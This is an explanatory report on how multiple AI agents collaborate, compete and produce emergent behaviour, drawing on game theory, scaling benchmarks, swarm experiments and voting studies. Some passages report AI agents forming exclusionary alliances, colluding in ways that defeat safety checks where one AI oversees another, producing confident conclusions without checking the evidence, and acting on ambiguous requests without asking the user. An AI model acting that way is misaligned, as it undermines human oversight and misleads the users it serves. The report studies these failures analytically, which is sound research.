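# Collaboration, competition and emergent behaviour among AI agents, and the risks of each

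## What the three modes of interaction are

A multi-agent system is two or more AI agents that share an environment and can affect one another. Computer scientists have studied such systems for decades, largely using game theory. For most of that time, the agents were programs that followed hand-written rules. Today they are more often large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, connected to software that lets them act. Groups of these agents write software together, argue opposite sides of a question, bid against one another in auctions and populate simulated towns.

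A system's mode of interaction is the way its agents' goals, information and actions affect one another. In the collaborative mode, agents share information and divide work toward a group goal. In the competitive mode, one agent's success reduces another's. In the emergent mode, local interactions produce a pattern across the whole population that nobody built into any single agent. These modes don't sort systems neatly, partly because "emergent" describes a different property from "collaborative" and "competitive", and partly because a system set up in one mode can end up in another.

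### From a language model to a system of agents

On its own, a language model takes in text and returns text. It has no memory from one call to the next and cannot perceive or change anything outside that text, according to Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of the field. An agent is a language model plus a surrounding program, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call the harness in *Agentic Large Language Models*. The harness writes the prompts, passes the model's commands to tools such as a web browser, and feeds the results back. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe this as a repeating cycle of planning, acting and observing the outcome, and they count a system as an agent only if it has this loop. By that definition, a coding system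 that edits a file, runs the tests, sees two fail and edits again is an agent, while a chatbot that suggests a bug fix in a single reply is not.

According to Reid and colleagues, a multi-agent system requires a link between agents, meaning any channel through which one agent affects what another does or knows. A message counts, and so does a file that both agents read and write. Two coding agents working on unrelated projects have no link unless they share a folder, which links them even if they never message each other. Copies of one model with identical instructions count as separate agents because each running copy has its own context.

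This is a low bar, and systems can meet it by accident. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few had deliberately connected their agents. The main exception was coding software in which an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to others and combines their results, starts several workers in parallel. But assistants that work for different employees may still interact through a shared calendar or codebase. Some established researchers would set the bar higher. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) relays their complaint that many systems sold as multi-agent lack real autonomy and social interaction. That may be fair as a point about terminology, but the low bar is better for studying risk, because two programs with very little autonomy can still overwrite each other's files.

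### A light formal description

Game theory offers a compact way to write all this down. The following is a simplified version of the framework in Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*:

- There are *N* agents, numbered 1 to *N*, in an environment with a current state *s*.
- At each step every agent *i* takes an action *a*ᵢ, and the actions together change the state.
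- Each agent receives an observation *o*ᵢ, which may reveal only part of the state.
- A rule *C*(*i*, *j*, *t*) equals 1 if agent *i* may send a message to agent *j* at time *t*, and 0 if it may not.
- Each agent has a payoff *u*ᵢ, a number that measures how well the state and the joint actions serve that agent's goal.
- The system as a whole has a separate payoff *U*.

An agent's policy turns its history of observations, messages and past actions into its next action. The message rule determines which agents may write to each other. If workers may exchange messages only with the orchestrator, the diagram of permitted messages is a star, while in an open discussion every agent may write to every other. Setting *C* to zero throughout prevents the agents from sending messages, but they can still affect each other because each agent's actions change the state that the others observe.

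The separate payoff *U* is important later in the report. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) builds the system's payoff from the agents' payoffs, for instance as a weighted sum. That is reasonable for a team but can go badly wrong for a market. If the only agents are sellers, the sum of their payoffs rises when they jointly raise prices, even though the buyers, who are not agents in the system, pay more. *U* therefore has to be able to account for people outside the group, as it can in the version by Huang and colleagues.

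A chess program has a score to maximise, but a language-model agent usually has a paragraph of instructions, so its payoff *u*ᵢ is only the analyst's summary of those instructions. Two agents with the same instructions may interpret them differently. *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* (Tran, Dao and colleagues, 2025) lists this as a source of friction in teams with a common objective.

### Two modes describe incentives, one describes origin

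Collaboration and competition can both be identified from the agents' payoffs. In a purely collaborative system, every agent has the same payoff, so whatever is good for one is equally good for all. In a purely competitive system, such as chess, the payoffs always add up to the same total, so any gain for one side is a loss for the other.

"The same payoff" can be ambiguous. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes identical goals from symmetric ones. Teammates who win a prize together or not at all have identical goals, while two people who each want a prize that only one can take have symmetric goals and are rivals. The distinction is easy to miss with AI agents, because a designer can give every copy of a model the same instruction. If that instruction is "get your proposal accepted", the copies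 are opponents, even though the designer may believe they share a goal.

Emergence concerns how the group's behaviour relates to what any single agent's instructions contain, so it cannot be determined from the payoffs. Van Duijn and colleagues therefore treat it as a separate dimension, a spectrum of designer control. At one end, the designer gives every agent a role, an objective and a protocol for talking to the others. At the other end, the designer places agents in an open environment and waits to see which habits and norms form. Cooperation and competition can occur anywhere on this spectrum.

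A system can be both emergent and collaborative. AgentVerse, a framework for joint problem-solving, takes its agents through four fixed stages: recruiting experts, deciding together, acting and evaluating. Van Duijn and colleagues report that, within these stages, agents began to volunteer help to their peers and to change their behaviour when others criticised it. The design called for neither of these, nor for the destructive behaviour that also emerged.

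Huang and colleagues observed the competitive counterpart in an experiment. Three agents, each instructed to pursue its own profit, together needed 30 hours of cheap computing time, but only 20 were available. When an agent could move another up the queue for free, two of the three tended to form an alliance, and the agent left out could not finish its job. No agent's instructions mentioned alliances, but the experimenters had written queueing rules that made alliances advantageous, so this emergent pattern was foreseeable.

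Emergence is also hard to establish in a population of language models, because the models learned from an enormous amount of human writing. If the agents in a simulated village settle on a system of taxes, they may have worked it out together, or each may have reproduced what it had learned about villages and taxes. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the line between emergence and retrieval as thin. Often an observer can check only the weaker claim that no agent's instructions contain the pattern.

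### Cooperation, competition and the mixture

Surveys of the field usually divide it differently. Tran and colleagues recognise cooperation, competition and "coopetition", in which agents work together on some things and compete on others, as in a negotiation. They use "collaboration" for all three, but elsewhere, and in what follows, it means only cooperation. Their list leaves out emergence, which is reasonable because it sorts systems by their goals.

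Tran and colleagues' formal definition of competition is too loose, because it requires only that no two agents have the same goal. A translator and a researcher working on the same academic article would meet it, yet they use roughly this team as an example of cooperation. Agents compete when their goals conflict, and different goals don't always conflict.

A definition by payoffs handles the mixture better. Hao and colleagues write the payoff of an agent with mixed motives as

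*u*ᵢ = αᵢ × (private payoff) + (1 − αᵢ) × (team payoff),

where αᵢ runs from 0, for a pure team player, to 1, for an agent whose instructions concern only its own result. Suppose an agent can either help a teammate or hoard a resource. Helping brings the team 10 and the agent privately nothing; hoarding brings the team 4 and the agent privately 8. Helping is then worth 10(1 − α) to the agent and hoarding 4 + 4α, so hoarding pays better as soon as α exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43. At α = 0.5 the agent gains 1 by switching from helping to hoarding. Hao and colleagues call this quantity the deviation gain, meaning the most an agent can add to its own reward by changing its behaviour while the others keep to theirs. A designer who wants cooperation to last has to bring it down to zero, with side payments or penalties if need be.

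The example also shows that cooperation can end abruptly. As an agent becomes more self-interested, it behaves exactly like a team player until it passes the threshold, then stops cooperating entirely. Agents that care only about their own results (α = 1) are not necessarily competing, since they may have nothing to do with each other.

Most real interactions lie somewhere in this middle region, but *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) notes that evaluations have historically been either cooperative or competitive. It is probably best to treat "collaborative" and "competitive" as the two ends of a scale, and to use each word for systems close to that end.

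### Three hard cases

Suppose a user gives the same problem to twenty agents, none of which can see the others' work, and keeps only the best answer. This is hardly a multi-agent system by Reid and colleagues' test, because no agent affects what another does or knows. The classifications also disagree about this case. Tran and colleagues count pooling finished outputs, for instance by majority vote, as late-stage collaboration. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025), which sorts systems for data analysis, has a third category, "independent", for agents that each complete their own task toward an overall goal. This category fits the twenty agents' behaviour best.

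The twenty agents' payoffs depend on how the designer scores them. They are rivals if an agent succeeds only when its own answer wins, and a team if they all succeed whenever the user gets a good answer. Yet with the same prompt and the same model, they would produce the same twenty answers under either scoring. The arrangement becomes competitive in practice when the selection affects the agents, either because training rewards the winners or because the prompt tells each agent that it is in a contest. An agent can then do better by appealing to whoever picks the winner.

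In a debate before a judge, two agents argue opposite sides and a third decides. Tran and colleagues assign a mode to each channel between agents, so the debaters compete with each other while the judge cooperates with both to reach a decision. This seems right, and it means that a system as a whole may not be simply competitive or cooperative. The designer wants a correct verdict, which is a shared goal, and uses rivalry to get it. The mode can also change over time. In LEGO, a framework for explaining causes and effects, three agents first cooperate to gather information, then an explainer and a critic face each other. A method's name is a poor guide to its mode. Some "debates" in the literature are collaborative, with agents criticising one another's reasoning until they agree on an answer.

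The opposite case to the twenty agents is two assistants that serve different users but draw on one budget. They form a system even if they never exchange a message, because whatever one uses is unavailable to the other. Suppose the budget is 100 units. If each task needs 40, the assistants are effectively independent. If each needs 60, only one can finish, so they are rivals. If each assistant could also do a slightly poorer job with 50, both could finish, so they have a reason to cooperate. The agents and their instructions are the same in all three cases. The mode depends on scarcity and on the options for dealing with it, so a smaller budget alone can turn independence into rivalry.

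### Intended mode and actual mode

For these reasons, it is useful to distinguish a system's intended mode, which the designer set up, from its actual mode, which the agents' behaviour shows. Hammond and colleagues classify failures in nearly these terms, by whether people want the agents to cooperate or compete and by whether the agents' objectives are identical, overlapping or opposed.

Conflict, in their scheme, is a failure to cooperate among agents with different objectives when the designer or the users needed them to work together. The technical definition is broad and covers any outcome in which some agent could have done better without another doing worse. If the two assistants each spend 50 units on the full-quality version and the money runs out with neither task done, that is conflict, because the cheaper version would have served both. If one assistant takes 60 and finishes while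 the other is left with 40 and fails, the strict definition does not apply, because any way of rescuing the second assistant's task would slightly lower the quality of the first's. The user whose task failed would still call it a conflict, so harm to another agent or to the group is the more practical test.

In collusion, by contrast, agents cooperate when the designer or the public needs them to compete. The standard example is sellers that keep prices high together, but collusion is also a concern for safety methods in which one AI system checks or argues against another, since these stop working if the two cooperate. Hammond and colleagues leave intent out of the definition because it may be hard to ascribe any to a simple trading algorithm. Words such as "collude" are best read as Reid and colleagues use them, to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects.

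Miscoordination fits the pair of terms less well. It occurs when agents share a goal but their actions don't fit together, so the incentives are collaborative and only the execution fails. Hammond and colleagues demonstrate it with two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, acting as drivers who must clear a path for an emergency vehicle. They trained one copy to pull over to the right, as is the practice in America, and the other to pull over to the left, as is the practice in India. Without this training, the models failed in 2 of 40 simulations; with it, they failed in 31 of 40. Because the experimenters chose conventions that clash, we can't infer much from these results about how often such failures occur on real tasks. But the results do show that two agents with the same goal can fail even when each follows a sound rule.

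Hammond and colleagues think miscoordination will tend to decrease as agents get better at communicating with and predicting one another. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because in those cases the agents' objectives are at odds with the outcome people want, and more capable agents pursue their objectives more effectively.

These cases can be hard to tell apart. Van Duijn and colleagues observe that an agent that fails to cooperate in a mixed-motive game may be bad at coordinating or may be reasoning its way to a private gain. The failure has to be one of skill only when all payoffs are identical. Someone who has only the transcript of a failed project may therefore be unable to tell whether the agents were competing or cooperating badly. Poor teamwork calls for clearer protocols, while rivalry calls for different incentives.

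Some failures occur even when agents interact in the intended mode. A team can share everything, coordinate smoothly and still agree on a wrong answer. Hammond and colleagues add seven risk factors that do not depend closely on the agents' incentives. Four are information asymmetries (some agents know what others do not), network effects (small changes in the agents or their connections alter the whole group), selection pressures (training and user choice favour undesirable behaviour) and destabilising dynamics (agents that adapt to one another set off feedback loops). The other three are problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (a combination of harmless parts has goals or abilities that none of the parts has) and multi-agent security (such systems create new openings for attack).

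## Collaboration: sharing information and dividing work

Agents with identical payoffs have no conflict of interest, but they still have to decide what to tell one another and who does what. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed a theory of these two choices in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). They define a team as a group whose members all want the same outcome but know different things and act separately. This definition also fits several language-model agents working on one job reasonably well.

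### What a team has to decide

In the notation of team theory, *x* is the state of the world, ηᵢ(*x*) is the part of it that agent *i* observes, αᵢ is the agent's policy and *U* is the payoff that all the agents share. The designer chooses the observations and the policies so as to maximise

E[*U*(α₁(η₁(*x*)), …, αₙ(ηₙ(*x*)), *x*)] − *K*(η),

where E is the average over possible states and *K* is the cost of gathering information and passing it on. A message changes η, because the agent that receives it now sees more.

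Suppose one agent has read a client's email and knows whether the client wants a report in English or French, and a second agent writes the report. The right language is worth 10 to the team and the wrong one nothing. If the two languages are equally likely, a writer that guesses earns 5 on average, so a message telling it the right language adds 5. If nine clients in ten want English, a writer that always uses English already earns 9 on average, so the same message adds only 1. A message is valuable to the extent that it changes what the recipient does. Each message also uses time and tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), so it is worth sending only if it adds more than it uses, and telling everyone everything is wasteful. The time and tokens are part of the coordination cost, as is any information the messages leave out.

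Dividing work raises a similar problem. If two agents each pick one of two jobs at random, they choose the same job half the time, and two copies of one model that reason identically may do so every time. They could avoid this by sending a message or by following a standing rule that agent 1 takes the first job. Assigned roles are rules of this kind, and agents can reuse them without sending more messages.

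### One task, four arrangements

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team. The teams differ mainly in which agents may write to which others. Suppose the task is to judge how a proposed merger would affect a company. A single agent searches the news, opens the company's filings with the financial regulator and follows up leads one at a time. Everything it has read stays in one context, so it doesn't have to brief other agents, but it may run out of steps before it has gathered enough information.

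In the *independent* arrangement, three agents each research the merger alone, and a final step joins their reports without comparing them. This saves the work of discussion, but the agents may all read the same filing, and if one misreads a revenue figure, the error stays in the combined report.

The *centralised* arrangement adds an orchestrator, which assigns news and regulation to one worker, the filings to a second and the effects on operations to a third. The workers report only to the orchestrator, which can compare their findings, ask for more research and write the answer. It can catch the misread figure if another worker's findings contradict it. But it sees only what the workers report, and if it splits the task badly, all three work on the wrong things.

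A *decentralised* team has nobody in charge. The three agents draft answers, read one another's drafts and revise them over several rounds, so any of them can correct the revenue figure. If every agent writes to every other, three agents have 6 one-way channels and ten agents have 90. Discussion can also lead the whole group to a wrong answer, a problem the next section covers.

In the *hybrid* arrangement, the orchestrator still assigns the work, but workers may also write to one another. The agent reading the filings can tell the one studying operations directly about a factory closure. The drawback is that a worker may get conflicting requests from the orchestrator and another worker.

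### When a team beats one agent

Kim and colleagues ran these five set-ups with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. They used the same prompts and tools for each set-up and aimed to give each the same amount of computation. Anthropic retired one model before the last two benchmarks were run, which left 260 configurations. The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change for the best and worst teams.

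| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | centralised, +80.8% | independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | decentralised, +9.2% | independent, −35% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | decentralised, +5.6% | independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | independent, +1.7% | centralised, −19.2% |
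| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | hybrid, −2.1% | independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | hybrid, −39.1% | independent, −70.0% |

The 80.8% gain is relative, a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% of tasks solved. The average change across all benchmarks and kinds of team was −0.3%, so knowing only that a system has several agents barely helps to predict whether it will do better.

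Judging from the logs, the extremes seem to differ because financial questions split naturally, with one agent studying costs while another studies the market, whereas each step in PlanCraft depends on the one before. A single agent made a diorite wall by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks into place and crafting the item. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. In team-theory terms, the messages used resources without changing any agent's action.

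Coordination also multiplied the number of turns, meaning rounds of reasoning and response. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task, decentralised teams 26.1, centralised teams 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. Kim and colleagues estimate that turns grow with roughly the 1.7th power of team size, so doubling a team more than triples them. Agents without a team failed to use facts established earlier in 15.8–25.2% of cases, and centralised teams reduced this to 8.3%. But coordination failures, such as misread messages and clashing assignments, rose from 1.8% in centralised teams to 12.4% in hybrid ones, and the hybrid teams' extra channels did not improve overall success.

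### Limits of the scaling results

Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks, but this threshold is uncertain. It comes from a regression model fitted to all 260 configurations, in which the effect of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236*P*, where *P* is the single agent's success rate measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect reaches zero at *P* = 0.17, which they convert to about 45%. However, the 0.040 is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.487). Varying only this term across its 95% confidence interval would move the crossing point from about 0.3 standard deviations below the average to almost 0.7 above.

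The evidence for the 0.236 coefficient looks stronger (p = 0.004) until the analysis allows for the tendency of results from the same benchmark to resemble one another, which raises the p-value to 0.105. Kim and colleagues nonetheless call this saturation effect their most robust finding. A different coefficient holds up in their checks, and it shows only that teams also tend to do well on tasks that a single agent does well.

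The table also doesn't fit a simple threshold well. Finance-Agent and Terminal-Bench have nearly the same single-agent success rate, yet the best team gained 80.8% on one and 1.7% on the other. The threshold did fit 94% of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Some ceiling must exist, because a team can add little when a single agent already solves nearly everything, but the exact figure of 45% is much less certain.

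Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, decentralised teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These are estimates, based on the logs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause, not of how many more wrong answers a team gives. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. It is also unclear what the 17.2 figure measures, since independent agents exchange no messages and the same analysis finds no coordination failures among them. In the regression, error amplification had no significant effect on success (p = 0.658).

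The independent teams were also handicapped because their final step neither compared answers nor took a vote. A system that runs several agents separately and keeps the majority answer could do considerably better. The poor results in the table therefore apply to unchecked parallel work and do not show that agents need to communicate.

The regression is only modestly predictive, accounting for about 37% of the variation in success on configurations left out of the fitting (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A much simpler version that uses only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so all the coordination measures together add very little. The full regression picked the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations left out, but it did worse on newer language models. It predicted that hybrid teams would do best at web research for GPT-5.2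 and two Gemini 3 models, but a centralised or decentralised team did best for all three.

The systems also may not have used equal amounts of computation. Kim and colleagues state that all systems had the same average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens. But they also report that single agents had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens as centralised teams, although the two succeeded about equally often. Both statements can be true only if the budget excludes some of the tokens the teams used. If so, the teams used more computation and still did no better on average, which strengthens the case against adding agents by default. Some of the gain on financial questions would also have come from the extra computation.

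### Swarms of 45 and 80 agents

Most of those teams had three or four members. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments on much larger groups of the company's Claude models. Two of the experiments tested collaboration.

In the first, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, received the same prompt and could post to a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were new and valid. With Claude Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws, compared with 21 found by independent agents that ran the same model and were each pointed at a particular section of code.

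The swarm used 27 million tokens and the independent agents 6.5 million, so the gap narrows to about 9.9 flaws per million tokens against 3.2. Anthropic had also confined the independent agents to the core code, while about half of the swarm's flaws lay outside it. Within the core code, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw. The comparison lacks a group of independent agents free to search anywhere, so it can't separate the benefit of communication from the benefit of choosing where to look. The swarm's agents did show some signs of real teamwork, building their own tools and specialising in particular kinds of flaw. But the swarm missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, which is a good reason to run both kinds of search.

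An agent that misses a flaw does not disrupt the other agents' searches, but in the second experiment the agents' work had to fit together. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game in a shared code repository. Anthropic tracked how many of the agents' proposed changes were merged into the main version and how much agents worked on files that others had also written.

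In swarms of 80, agents running two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files and proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively. Many of these changes conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running the newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents had a high acceptance rate while also doing substantial work on shared files.

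Keeping to separate files is a reasonable strategy, and human programmers also divide projects into modules so that they need to communicate less. But it works only if someone makes sure the modules fit together. All the games were poor, with confusing interfaces and steep learning curves, so a high acceptance rate shows that agents avoided collisions but is little evidence that they built something good together.

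Anthropic also varied how the swarms were organised. It told some to form teams, gave others a list of teams to form, and put one agent in charge of others as chief executive. This made little difference. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, similarly found that when agents debate a question, neither explicit roles nor an increase from three agents to seven significantly reduced failures. Letting the agents retrieve documents did reduce failures significantly, cutting the rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that require combining several facts.

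### Duplicated roles, unasked questions and lost meaning

The standard list of ways such teams fail comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025). They studied 150 logs closely and identified 14 types of failure in three categories: system design (for example, an agent disobeys its role), misalignment between agents (one ignores what another has told it) and verification (nobody checks the result properly). They then released more than 1,600 logs from seven software frameworks, labelled by a language model. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) cites a kappa of 0.77 for the model's agreement with human experts, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

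*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) reanalyses 1,642 of these logs and finds design failures in 58.1%, misalignment between agents in 53.3% and verification failures in 55.2%. At least one type of failure appears in 75.3%, so a log with any failure typically has two or more types, which makes it difficult to name a single cause. The misalignment figure is also hard to interpret because 597 of the logs come from a framework whose records almost never show one agent handing over to another.

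For the remaining frameworks, the same analysis estimates that a single handoff stays on target between 94.4% and 97.7% of the time, depending on which failures count. Errors accumulate over successive handoffs, so if they fail independently, a job with 20 handoffs stays on target throughout only 32% to 63% of the time. The models behind the logs date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

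Huang and colleagues, whose experiment on queueing for computing time appeared in the previous section, tested several of these failures in isolation. In one test, an agent divided a market-research report for a coffee shop among three workers, and GPT-5 scored how much their work overlapped. All 18 runs had some duplication. It was worst in a task that needed only two workers, because the allocating agent gave the third work anyway.

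Huang and colleagues also conclude that duplication rises when the workers can see the user's original request. Their scores only partly support this. The average rose from 4.3 to 7.0 for the two-worker task, but was 2.7 either way for the clearest request. With three runs per condition, the safest conclusion is that extra information can lead workers to do work outside their roles when the division of labour is already loose.

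A second test concerned ambiguous requests, such as a trip to a place name that several cities share. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, always asked for clarification when it worked alone. When the same model served as a planner that passed instructions to booking agents, it never asked, and in one case it chose a Springfield for the user. A trading team likewise turned an unspecified trade into an order to buy. In the two scenarios where the agents receiving the instructions had enough information to notice the ambiguity, they never asked either. However, the planner not only had teammates but was also instructed to produce a plan, and that instruction might suppress questions even in an agent working alone.

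Meaning can also get lost as agents pass information to each other. In a third test, one agent interpreted a technical report on a product, a second turned the interpretation into an advertisement, and a third polished the advertisement. Only the first saw the report. GPT-5 rated the final text for drift from the source on a scale from 1 to 10, and the averages for five products ranged from 5.7 to 7.3. Scores of 4 to 6 mean that the text omitted important limits, as when a device that is waterproof only in pools becomes "beach-ready". Some of the drift probably comes from the genre, because advertising copy tends to exaggerate whoever writes it. The test did not include a single agent writing from the full report for comparison.

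The coffee-shop and advertising tests support opposite conclusions about whether workers should see the original material. Workers that could see the original request sometimes duplicated work, while workers that could not see the original report had no way to correct a distortion. A sensible compromise is to show the original material to the agent that checks the final result and give the other workers narrower briefs.

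But the checking agent has to use that access. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of forecasting agents in which the later ones never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence, and the chain still produced a confident probability. Even when an agent is sent the right information, it may ignore it. Ignoring received input was one of the two most common errors in the failed runs that *Ask Your Advisor* examines, where agents could consult a stronger model.

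Agents may also leave their roles because the scoring rewards it. Huang and colleagues simulated a warehouse in which a slow picker fetched items and a fast packer shipped them. Each agent earned points for its own operations and lost points while idle. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the packer started picking in 9 of 10 runs, and with GPT-4o mini it never did. Huang and colleagues count every switch as a failure, but they did not measure whether switching changed how much the warehouse shipped. A packer that helps at the bottleneck could be helping the team. The underlying problem is that the designer wanted the agents to work as a team but scored them individually.

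### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest collaboration described so far is in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that it can when a smooth external force acts on the fluid.

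The company divided its agents into groups and let them communicate within each group. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others tried to disprove it. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. Researchers then moved agents from other problems and gave them that solution as a starting point. They later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and add them to new prompts. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

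This is closest to the hybrid arrangement. The agents discussed freely within each group and decided how to approach the problem. People, helped by Codex, acted as the orchestrator, deciding which problems deserved more agents and when groups should learn from one another.

The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens of output, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. Going by the averages Kim and colleagues report, the teams they tested sent one every few hundred tokens. Coordination overhead that would overwhelm a tightly coupled team is easier to manage when agents work alone for long stretches and message each other only occasionally. Mathematics also suits this way of working because a checker can verify a finished proof regardless of which agents contributed to it or how well they understood one another.

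It is unknown how much the collaboration contributed, because OpenAI reports no attempt by a single agent with the same budget or by thousands of agents that could not communicate. The underlying model was also much stronger than any the company had released, and researchers replaced it with a further trained version partway through.

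## How collaborating agents agree on a wrong answer

Computers can't check some answers, such as which job candidate is best, the way they can check a proof. For these questions, designers often ask several agents and take the majority's answer, or let the agents talk until they agree. Either method can do better than a single agent, but can also leave the whole team confident in the same wrong answer.

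### The case for taking a vote

The best-known argument for pooling judgements is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for a choice between two options, one of which is correct. The theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that each voter is right or wrong independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1.

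Take five agents that are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are, which has the probability

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.84.

When 25 agents are each right 70% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 98% of the time. But if the agents always make the same mistakes, they amount to a single voter, and the majority is right 70% of the time however many there are.

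Most real groups fall somewhere in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another but doesn't make them independent, because they may all have seen the same misleading evidence. Suppose a quarter of the questions contain a misleading clue, and each agent gets only 10% of those right but 90% of the rest. Each agent is still right 70% of the time overall, and the agents still answer each question separately.

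| How the agents err | 1 agent | 5 agents | 25 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 70% | 84% | 98% |
| Together on misleading questions | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Always together | 70% | 70% | 70% |

In the middle row, voting nearly eliminates errors on the straightforward questions but makes errors more common on the misleading ones. A single agent answers 10% of the misleading questions correctly, but a majority vote of five agents gets less than 1% right. Adding agents can never raise the group's overall accuracy above 75%.

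### How many votes nine models are worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how close real models come to independence. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whichever one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. On average, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they err on exactly the same items. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent voters whose average would be equally precise. For *k* voters with an average correlation φ, it is

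*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

As *k* grows, the result approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6, so adding more models of the same kind would barely help. The majority was right on 72.0% of the items, but a simulation of independent voters with the same individual error patterns predicted about 94%. Even when all nine models gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

The best single model scored 71.8%, almost as much as the whole panel. This comparison slightly understates the benefit of voting, because nobody knows in advance which model will do best, and the panel did beat the average model, which scored about 67.5%. Some of the shared errors may also be defensible readings, since Kohli deliberately included many sentences that annotators disagreed on. However, the panel was worth only 2.0 votes on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

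*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) similarly found that a majority vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model, answering 84.3% of the questions correctly compared with 90.5%. At least one model chose the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports a more extreme case in share trading, where the calls made by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek had a correlation of 0.96, making their three votes equivalent to only 1.03 independent votes. Both papers combined different models, and copies of one model have even more in common.

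### Facts that nobody mentions

A vote leaves out the agents' reasons, so one remedy is to let them talk first. But on problems that psychologists call hidden profiles, discussion often fails because the agents know different things, which is when it should help most.

Suppose four agents must choose between options A and B. All four know the same three merits of A. B has four merits, and each agent knows a different one. If the merits are equally important, each agent sees three points for A and one for B. An immediate vote would therefore be unanimous for A, even though the agents' pooled facts favour B by four to three.

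No agent prefers B until three of them have each mentioned one of B's merits. After the first agent speaks, the other three count three points for A and two for B. After the second speaks, the two that have stayed silent see a tie. The first message changes nobody's vote, so in team theory it has no value by itself. An agent that considers each message separately therefore has no reason to send the first one, although all four together would show that B is better.

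People have the same difficulty. *Consilience* (2026) traces the hidden profile to a 1985 paper by the psychologists Stasser and Titus and cites a 2012 meta-analysis of later experiments, in which groups talked much more about what everyone already knew than about what only one member knew. These groups found the right answer less often than groups whose members all had the full information.

Anthropic ran such a test on its Claude models in the study that included the swarms. Groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two properties to buy, and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, groups running Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time.

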